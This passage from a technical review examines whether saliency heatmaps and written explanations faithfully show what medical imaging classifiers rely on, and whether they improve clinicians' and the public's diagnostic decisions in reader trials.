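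| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backprop | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Every method failed at least one criterion. XRAI located disease best, but its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized, so some of its success probably came from the image and not from what the network had learned. It was also the most consistent method. Its maps from two networks of the same design had a similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.176 for SmoothGrad maps and 0.976 for outlines from networks trained to draw them.

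Some of these results depend on how a pass was defined. Guided Backprop passed the randomization test here but had failed the original version, which used photographs and a different standard. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps for the trained and random networks were less alike than its maps for two different patients. The 0.5 mark is only the middle of the scale, and two networks may have different maps because they use different evidence. The localization results are more robust, although heatmap methods were not designed to draw outlines, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge.

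### Radiologists as the benchmark

Researchers built CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with outlines of disease, and in 2022 used it to compare heatmaps with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten conditions. Three others drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point for each condition. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods against the same references, and Grad-CAM was generally the best.

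On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the proportion of cases in which its strongest point fell inside the outline, was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hits. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular abnormalities, partly because its coarse grid turns them into large blobs. Its overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly better for any condition. Radiologists use some discretion in drawing borders, which may partly explain Grad-CAM's better overlap on those two conditions.

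A model can also detect something accurately while its heatmap highlights the wrong place. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the heatmap's strongest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

Overlap rose with the model's confidence for all ten conditions, and the researchers suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use when the model makes a confident positive prediction. But the correlation across all conditions was only 0.285. Some of it probably arose because the researchers blanked the map whenever the model's probability was below a chosen level, and a blank map has no overlap. When they used hits instead of overlap, and only films that showed the condition, higher confidence was linked to better localization for four of the ten conditions.

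### Newer models and unfamiliar hospitals

Newer architectures have not closed the gap with radiologists. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without further training for the task. The best, CARZero, had an average hit rate of 33% on CheXlocalize. Its hit rate was 87% for an enlarged heart but only 18% for a pneumothorax. Models that classified findings better also tended to locate them better, except for small findings, which a model could recognize well and still locate badly.

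In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the most useful recent test for a hospital, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether a heatmap can be used to tell that a particular result is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, on X-rays from one US hospital. They then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, a second US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. On a set of 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 58% for the convolutional network and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists.

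Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable. For each flag, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest fills}}.$$

A map spread evenly over the image has $E = 1$. If sensible-looking maps tended to accompany correct results, $E$ would be higher for true findings than for false alarms. At the training hospital, $E$ distinguished true findings from false alarms no better than guessing for the convolutional network (an area under the ROC curve of 0.484) and barely better for the transformer (0.524). Each model's own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. Adding $E$ to a confidence-based error detector improved it negligibly at best.

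In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps carried some information about errors (0.618), but this made the error detector perform worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany false alarms, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so a detector tuned before the move gave the maps the wrong weight. Keeping the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi cut the false alarm rate from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%.

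These maps passed the randomization test, so they did depend on what the models had learned. They failed to reveal errors for a different reason. In a convolutional network of this type, Grad-CAM's map $M_c$, before the method discards negative values, satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $HW$ is the number of cells in the map, $z_c$ is the score for condition $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image and adds no independent check on it. A confident false alarm has a high score, so its map must contain strong evidence somewhere, and that evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a real finding.

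The study included no radiologists using the maps, and a radiologist can see more in a heatmap than how much of it lies in the chest. It also did not test attribution methods designed for transformers, and those may do better. *Saliency-Bench* reports that a transformer's attention maps, which show how it weights different image patches, scored higher than convolutional heatmaps across eight datasets. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The transformer's attention maps did better. However, better localization would not show that attention maps can detect errors at a new hospital.

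### What a misplaced heatmap implies about the model

When a heatmap misses the disease, the model may be using the wrong evidence, the heatmap may be showing the model's evidence incorrectly, or both. The CheXlocalize researchers could not tell which of these explained their results, and a radiologist looking at a single map can't either.

Some rough numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose that 20% of models like the hospital's rely on the wrong evidence, and that a heatmap method is faithful 70% of the time whichever kind of model it explains. Suppose also that only a faithful map of a sound model marks the disease. The probability that a model is faulty, given a misplaced map, is then

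$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 45\%.$$

The model is still slightly more likely to be sound than faulty, so a hospital would probably be wrong to reject it on this evidence. If the method were faithful 95% of the time, the probability that the model is faulty would rise to 83%. A misplaced heatmap is therefore strong evidence against a model only if the method has passed tests of faithfulness.

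A map that marks the right area can also mislead. The average mask marked the right area fairly often without using a model, and an unfaithful map could do the same by highlighting prominent parts of the image. The outline may leave out something the model used. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest drain, which implies a pneumothorax but lies mostly outside the outlined area. A map that marked the drain would score badly for localization even if it were faithful.

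The removal test with matching control areas helps separate these cases. If removing a marked area outside the lung has a much larger effect than removing the control areas, the fault probably lies with the model. If the effect is no larger, the fault more likely lies with the map.

### Planted shortcut cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this ambiguity by building models with known faults. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added a cue, such as a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background, to the training images of only one class.

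They then checked whether the model had learned the cue by adding it to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the class linked to the cue, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%. This check uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on any explanation being right.

Heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the researchers knew the cue and gave the faulty models images containing it. On the hand X-rays, similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was about 0.66 for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.81 for Guided Backprop. No method reliably revealed the background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

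False alarms were also common. Maps for sound models marked the tag too, even though it had almost no effect on the models' results. For the dog photographs, the similarity between these maps and the ideal map for a faulty model was between 0.73 and 0.81. An auditor who saw such a map could easily reject a good model. A faulty model's map also couldn't reveal the tag on images that didn't contain it, so someone who didn't suspect the tag would need luck to come across images that did.

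Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants rated each model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the models might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings for faulty models, where a lower rating is better.

| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
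|---|---:|---:|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so unwarned participants did not reject the faulty models. Among warned participants, only those given concept scores rejected them. Concept scores measure how much a model's result depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would have less time.

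*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, a person may not notice traces of a cue in an explanation even if a measurement can detect them.

### Shortcut cues in COVID-19 classifiers

Heatmaps have helped expose real shortcut cues. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of a printed letter, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

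Similar networks trained on such a collection had an area under the ROC curve of 0.992 on new films from the same sources, but only 0.76 on films from elsewhere. Networks trained on a second collection, with positive and negative films from the same region of Spain, did no better, scoring 0.995 and 0.70. Performance also dropped on outside films when the networks were simpler, and when films counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This last result made it less likely that different definitions of the disease caused the drop.

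The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they frequently marked the letters that label the left or right side of the film. Some marked arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then gathered two further kinds of evidence. First, they trained generative networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as they should have, but they often changed the letters and the borders of the image too.

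Second, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film and, as a control, swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect, which confirmed that the classifier relied on them. In the positive film, the swap lowered the model's log-odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37. But 4.37 still corresponds to a probability of about 99%, so the marker was not the only reason for the positive prediction. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film also raised the predicted odds.

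Heatmaps helped the team decide what to test here. The team already knew how the data had been collected and that accuracy fell elsewhere, so they were in a much better position than Adebayo's unwarned participants. They could also compare many films, whereas a radiologist sees one patient's map at a time. Heatmaps alone support a much weaker conclusion, as *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows. Its maps marked the lungs along with tubes, wires and annotations, which it describes only as possible shortcut cues.

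Researchers can also confirm a shortcut cue without heatmaps. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that pneumothorax classifiers performed worse when the test excluded films with chest drains, which is evidence that they relied on the drains. This method requires someone to suspect drains and label them. Testing at another hospital doesn't require a specific suspicion, but it misses cues that both hospitals share. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex at both sites, so a difference in infection rates between men and women could inflate accuracy at each. They concluded that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their evidence supports explanations as one part of an audit, alongside testing at other hospitals and altering the suspected cues.

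### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

All of these studies assume that nobody is trying to mislead. But Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) note in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that people can alter a model so that its explanations look acceptable while its predictions stay the same. A vendor that wants to sell software, or a lender accused of discrimination, has a motive to offer an explanation that hides the real basis of a result. It may not need to alter the model, since it could try several explanation methods and show only the most reassuring explanation.

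An explanation from an interested party should count as that party's claim about the model. To test it, an independent auditor needs access to the exact version in use and should choose the cases. The auditor should rely more on changing the inputs than on looking at explanations, because if the model uses a shortcut cue, changing that cue will change the scores even if the heatmap looks reasonable. The auditor still has to think of testing the cue, so records of where the training data came from can be more valuable than another set of heatmaps.

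### Models trained to locate disease

For locating disease, Arun and colleagues recommend models trained to draw boxes or outlines. Theirs beat every heatmap method on both collections. The main drawback is that experts have to mark the disease on thousands of training films. The results are also far from perfect, with a score of only 0.404 for pneumothorax.

An outline from a separate model does not explain the classifier's score. The classifier could rely on a chest drain while the other model correctly outlines the pneumothorax, and the radiologist would see a reassuring picture. A hospital can avoid this by basing the decision on the outlining model, for example by raising an alert only when the outlined area exceeds a certain size. A shortcut cue could still affect where that model draws the outline.

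Training a model to locate disease can make its maps more precise without improving them on every test of faithfulness. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* compares four kinds of map for brain tumors on MRI scans. One used a decoder, a component that rebuilds a full-size image from a network's internal features. That map's strongest point was inside the tumor in 80.2% of cases, compared with 6.4% to 21.9% for the others. It also did best on one removal test, but a different map did best on another, which masked the top 10% of each map.

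### Training for steadier heatmaps

Another remedy changes the classifier so that its gradients vary less from one image to a slightly different one. Bhusal and colleagues explain the idea with a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, whose gradient map is $\phi(x) = H'(w^T x)\,w$. For two nearby images $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

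The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the model's response bends. A model with gentler bends and smaller weights must therefore have steadier maps. The proof covers only this simple model, so the researchers tested the idea experimentally on deeper networks.

The researchers first used adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even when someone has slightly changed the image to cause a mistake. They then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. With both changes, heatmaps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. Adversarial training lowered scores on a second measure, which compares changes in the heatmap with changes in the model's output, and the blurring recovered part of the loss. Ordinary networks scored best on that measure in all six main comparisons.

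Adversarial training and blurring together made the networks much less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when blurring was added. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 90.9% to 80.8% with both changes. Bhusal and colleagues compared the heatmaps only on images that all the networks classified correctly, so their comparison leaves out the errors these changes introduced.

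Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated maps for CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the model's classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for networks with both changes. The steadier maps raised their trust even though the networks that produced them were about ten percentage points less accurate on both sets of images. The study included no medical images, so a hospital that is offered software trained this way should first compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary version on the hospital's own films.

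## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

A heatmap can show exactly what a model relied on and still make no difference to a radiologist's decisions, or make them worse. Testing whether explanations help means giving them to the people who will use them and counting their mistakes, not just asking for their opinions. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the software, which is only helpful if the software is right.

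### Designing the trial

A trial needs three conditions: people working unaided, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with its explanation. Comparing the first two measures the value of the model, and comparing the last two measures the value of the explanation. The pneumothorax trial in Kaohsiung left out the prediction-alone condition.

The trial also needs enough wrong predictions. If a model is right 95% of the time, it will make only about five errors on 100 films, too few to show whether an explanation helps people catch them. Testers therefore raise the error rate to a known level. One way is to include more films that the model gets wrong. These films tend to be difficult for people too, so the testers also need to measure how well readers do on them without help.

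The other way is to change the model's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a trial in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the investigators moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, making them wrong but still believable. The drawback is that a heatmap computed for the original result may not look like the heatmap of a real error.

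Testers should report results for right and wrong predictions separately. If a proportion $a$ of predictions are right, the overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Reporting the two changes separately lets a hospital insert its own model's accuracy for $a$. The result will be approximate, because people who see an error in one film out of five probably become more suspicious than people who see one in fifty.

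Another choice is whether people record their own judgment before or after they see the prediction. Cabitza (2023) lists this among the choices researchers must make when studying doctors who work with AI, along with who the intended users are, whether they get explanations, and what kind. A trial should use the order people will follow at work, or compare both orders.

For the hospital's pneumothorax software, 24 radiologists could each read 240 films, divided into three equally difficult sets of 80. Each radiologist would read one set unaided, one with the score, and one with the score and heat map, and the sets would rotate so that every film appears equally often in each condition. Most films should be ones that radiologists consider probably normal, because the map matters most for those. If the software is wrong on 16 films in each set, each condition yields 384 readings of those films,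 enough to measure the map's effect on them to within about 7 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few radiologists make most of the mistakes. Measuring smaller effects would require more readers or more films.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A radiologist who agrees with a model's wrong prediction hasn't necessarily relied on it, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Measuring reliance therefore requires recording the judgment she makes without the prediction as well as her final one.

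Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, give definitions for estimates on a numerical scale. Let $y$ be the true value, $m$ the model's estimate, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the person's estimates before and after seeing it. Then

$$\text{the person relied on the model if } |p_2-m|<|p_1-m|,$$
$$\text{the model was better if } |m-y|<|p_1-y|.$$

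Over-reliance is relying on the model when it was not better, and under-reliance is failing to rely on it when it was better. All other cases are appropriate reliance.

These definitions depend on whether a person was justified in moving toward the model's estimate, regardless of whether their own estimate improved. Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a sonographer estimates 200 days, and the model estimates 222. If the sonographer then changes her estimate to 211, her error falls from 10 days to 1, but this counts as over-reliance because the model's error of 12 days was larger than her original error. A trial should therefore report people's errors along with their reliance.

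Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants did this three times, at least a day apart, once unaided, once with a model's estimate, and once with both the estimate and an explanation. The model made its estimates by comparing parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed the parts that matched.

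The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because the explanations always came last. The rate of appropriate reliance hardly changed, at 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

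Individual results varied widely. Two clinicians improved by 7.1 days with the explanations, but four of the ten did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Each clinician judged only 65 images, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience and views on AI, predicted who would benefit. One participant found the explanations "very confusing", and another wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be explanation enough. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging age by eye, so they may have had more reason than usual to defer to the model.

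In a larger study of specialists, explanations improved average accuracy more clearly, but their effect again varied from person to person. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations in terms that dermatologists use. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

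### Skin diagnosis by the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). The pool of photographs was half melanomas and half nevi, and half of the pool showed dark skin. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Everyone answered twice for each photograph, once with the AI's help and once without. In one condition, people answered alone first, and in the other, they saw the AI's suggestion first.

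Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the paragraphs to support the other model's prediction. They could be plausible, but they did not describe how that model had reached its prediction.

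The table shows how each form of help changed accuracy, in percentage points. The last column applies the formula above, with ten right predictions and two wrong ones.

| Form of help | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

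Written reasons had the best average (last column), but every form of explanation that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The harm per wrong prediction was always about 1.6 or 1.7 times the benefit per right one. An explanation that helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones would have increased the benefit without increasing the harm. These explanations apparently just made people follow the model more.

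The written reasons rarely described features that weren't there. More often, they applied a real medical criterion to an unclear feature. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written reason was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so an untrained person had little reason to object. Written reasons had the clearest advantage over heatmaps and similar images among explanations that three dermatologists had rated as low quality. When the model was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

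### When the cost of errors changes the answer

The averages treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that an error the AI causes is $c$ times as bad as an error it prevents. For 100 people judging 12 photographs each, the figures in the table imply these totals:

| Form of help | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| Prediction alone | 86 | 29.2 | $86 - 29.2c$ |
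| With written reasons | 134 | 42.2 | $134 - 42.2c$ |

Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons prevent 48 more errors and cause 13 more. They become the worse choice when an error they cause is more than about 3.7 times as bad as one they prevent ($13c > 48$, where $c$ is that ratio).

By that point, however, both forms of help are worse than no AI. The net benefit of written reasons falls to zero when $c$ is about 3.2, and that of the prediction alone when $c$ is about 2.9. On these figures, written reasons are the best option when $c$ is below about 3.2 and deciding without the AI is best when it is higher, so the prediction alone is never best. Finding this out requires a trial that includes people deciding without the AI.

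The 3.7 threshold also depends on how often the model is right. With $a$ again as the proportion of right predictions, it is

$$c^* = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{13.4-8.6}{21.1-14.6} \approx 0.74\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The threshold would be about 14 for a model that was right 95% of the time and about 1.7 for one that was right 70% of the time, assuming people responded to each prediction as they did in the experiment.

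These thresholds are imprecise because each form of help had only about 310 decisions in which the model was wrong. After statistical adjustment, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra harm from written reasons at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The true threshold for the experiment could therefore be anywhere from a little below 3 to many times higher.

For skin cancer, the type of error the AI prevents also matters. Across all four forms of help, accuracy rose by about 11 points on harmless moles but only about 1 point on melanomas. Most of the prevented errors were therefore false alarms, which might have led to an unnecessary doctor's visit. If even some of the errors the AI caused were missed melanomas, $c$ could easily exceed 3.7, because a missed melanoma can be fatal. Real users also photograph far more harmless moles than melanomas. A company planning to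 add written reasons to a public skin app should first measure how often those reasons persuade people to ignore a melanoma.

### How the physicians did

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. The model correctly diagnosed about 9.5 of the 12 on average. Unaided, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and the model's help raised this by about 21 percentage points.

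Accounts of how written reasons affected the physicians seem to conflict. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the physicians performed best with the prediction alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* emphasizes that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites published gains of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that is not statistically significant.

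All three accounts are accurate. The physicians gained from every form of help. They gained least from written reasons, but the difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance, since the preprint's interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The study therefore gives no good evidence that adding written reasons made the physicians more accurate, and only weak evidence that it reduced the benefit of the prediction. Written reasons did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful if it led unsure physicians to refer patients to a dermatologist.

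The claim that the physicians resisted the AI's errors is less well supported, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time can't lose more than 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, however often she accepts wrong advice. To measure resistance, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the model's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also classed participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the model was right, a measure with a similar problem. A physician who saw two or three wrong predictions, ignored the AI entirely and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 75% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could be counted as deferential. This problem also helps explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any suggestions. Among the public, they scored 65.8% unaided, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

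Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians to check whether its difficulty explained the result. The students were more deferential, which supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because less skilled people are more likely to be counted as deferential anyway.

### Whether people should decide first

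Seeing the AI's suggestion first seemed to make people defer to it more. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written reasons. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

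The evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks, because the order made no significant difference to anyone's final accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary research on diagnostic software, whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has already decided may be better at rejecting wrong suggestions but also more likely to reject correct ones.

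Having the radiologist read the film before she sees the output of the hospital's software still seems the better rule. It gives the hospital a record of what she thought before the software could influence her, which is needed to measure reliance on the software during normal work.

### Other evidence that clinicians over-rely

Earlier trials are less reassuring about clinicians than the physicians' results in dermatology. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with AI predictions, some of them from deliberately biased models. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points with both predictions and heatmap explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points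 without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm, even though one of the main reasons for using them is to reveal such biases.

Euronews (2024) reports a trial in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. With local explanations, which marked part of the X-ray, physicians were 92.8% accurate when the AI was right and 23.6% accurate when it was wrong. With global explanations, which showed similar earlier cases, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. The physicians did very badly when the AI was wrong, but these figures alone don't show how many of those X-rays they would have misread without its advice.

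In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with no explanation and others with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the model, so medical training doesn't reliably protect people from persuasive text. Heatmaps and written explanations complemented each other, which suggests that a second kind of explanation can offset some weaknesses of the first.

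### Radiologists who reject correct advice

A trial on brain hemorrhage found that under-reliance on AI did more harm than over-reliance, which gets most of the attention. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant read the same 50 head CT scans in three sessions: unaided, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, so practice is less likely to account for the results than in a trial where the explanations always come last.

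*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, and that the advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with unaided reading. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. Part of this gain must come from the prediction itself, because the comparison is with unaided reading. However, Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance, mainly by helping with difficult scans that showed a hemorrhage. Annotations did not make reading significantly faster, perhaps because people took time to check them.

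The harm from under-reliance depends partly on how often the advice was right. Of the 50 scans, the advice was right on 40 and wrong on 10. A reader who rejected 10% of the right advice would make four errors. To make four errors through over-reliance, she would have to accept 40% of the wrong advice. As a model improves, under-reliance will cause a larger share of the errors even if people reject right advice and accept wrong advice at the same rates.

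It also matters whether the model performs better than the person using it. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a clinical study in which radiologists alone detected brain hemorrhages better than the AI alone. Using the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance or shorten their reporting time. Radiologists may therefore be right to overrule such a model often.

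Under-reliance also occurs outside brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants recorded their own judgment first, and AI advice then raised their average accuracy by only two points. They rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the rejections did more harm. Answering first may have contributed to this, since participants had to change their answer to accept advice they disagreed with.

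### Written advice for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of written advice matters. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

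Radiologists who saw an AI's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Radiologists who saw only the diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists notice errors.

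Their data on when radiologists followed the advice don't fit this conclusion very well. The ranges below cover both correct and flawed explanations from GPT-4.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons did better than those given only a diagnosis because they followed correct advice more often. The two groups followed wrong advice about equally often. Those given reasons followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasons were flawed and 91% when the reasons were correct. Flawed reasons should have made them more doubtful if they were using the reasons to check the diagnosis.

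The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4's plain diagnosis was right in 75% of cases, the first item on its list in 65%, and its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons in 80%. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. On those cases, the group with the list scored 95.8% and the group with step-by-step reasons 94.0%. Each group also had only about 25 radiologists, so one group could have been more skilled by chance.

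The result for the list is a reason for caution about Tim Miller's proposal to show doctors evidence for and against several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may take five named options as a complete set and stop thinking of others. GPT-4 also ranked the options and justified them only briefly, which fell short of the balanced evidence Miller had in mind.

### Why the results differ

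Whether users can check an explanation accounts for much of the disagreement. An annotation on a CT scan marks blood in a particular place, and the reader can look there and decide whether she agrees. An attribution marks an area that influenced the model's score, and she can't check that influence by looking. Attributions are also poor at locating disease. The trial of annotated brain scans therefore supports showing people where to look, but it is not evidence for attributions. It also doesn't show that the annotations were faithful, since unfaithful outputs can improve decisions too.

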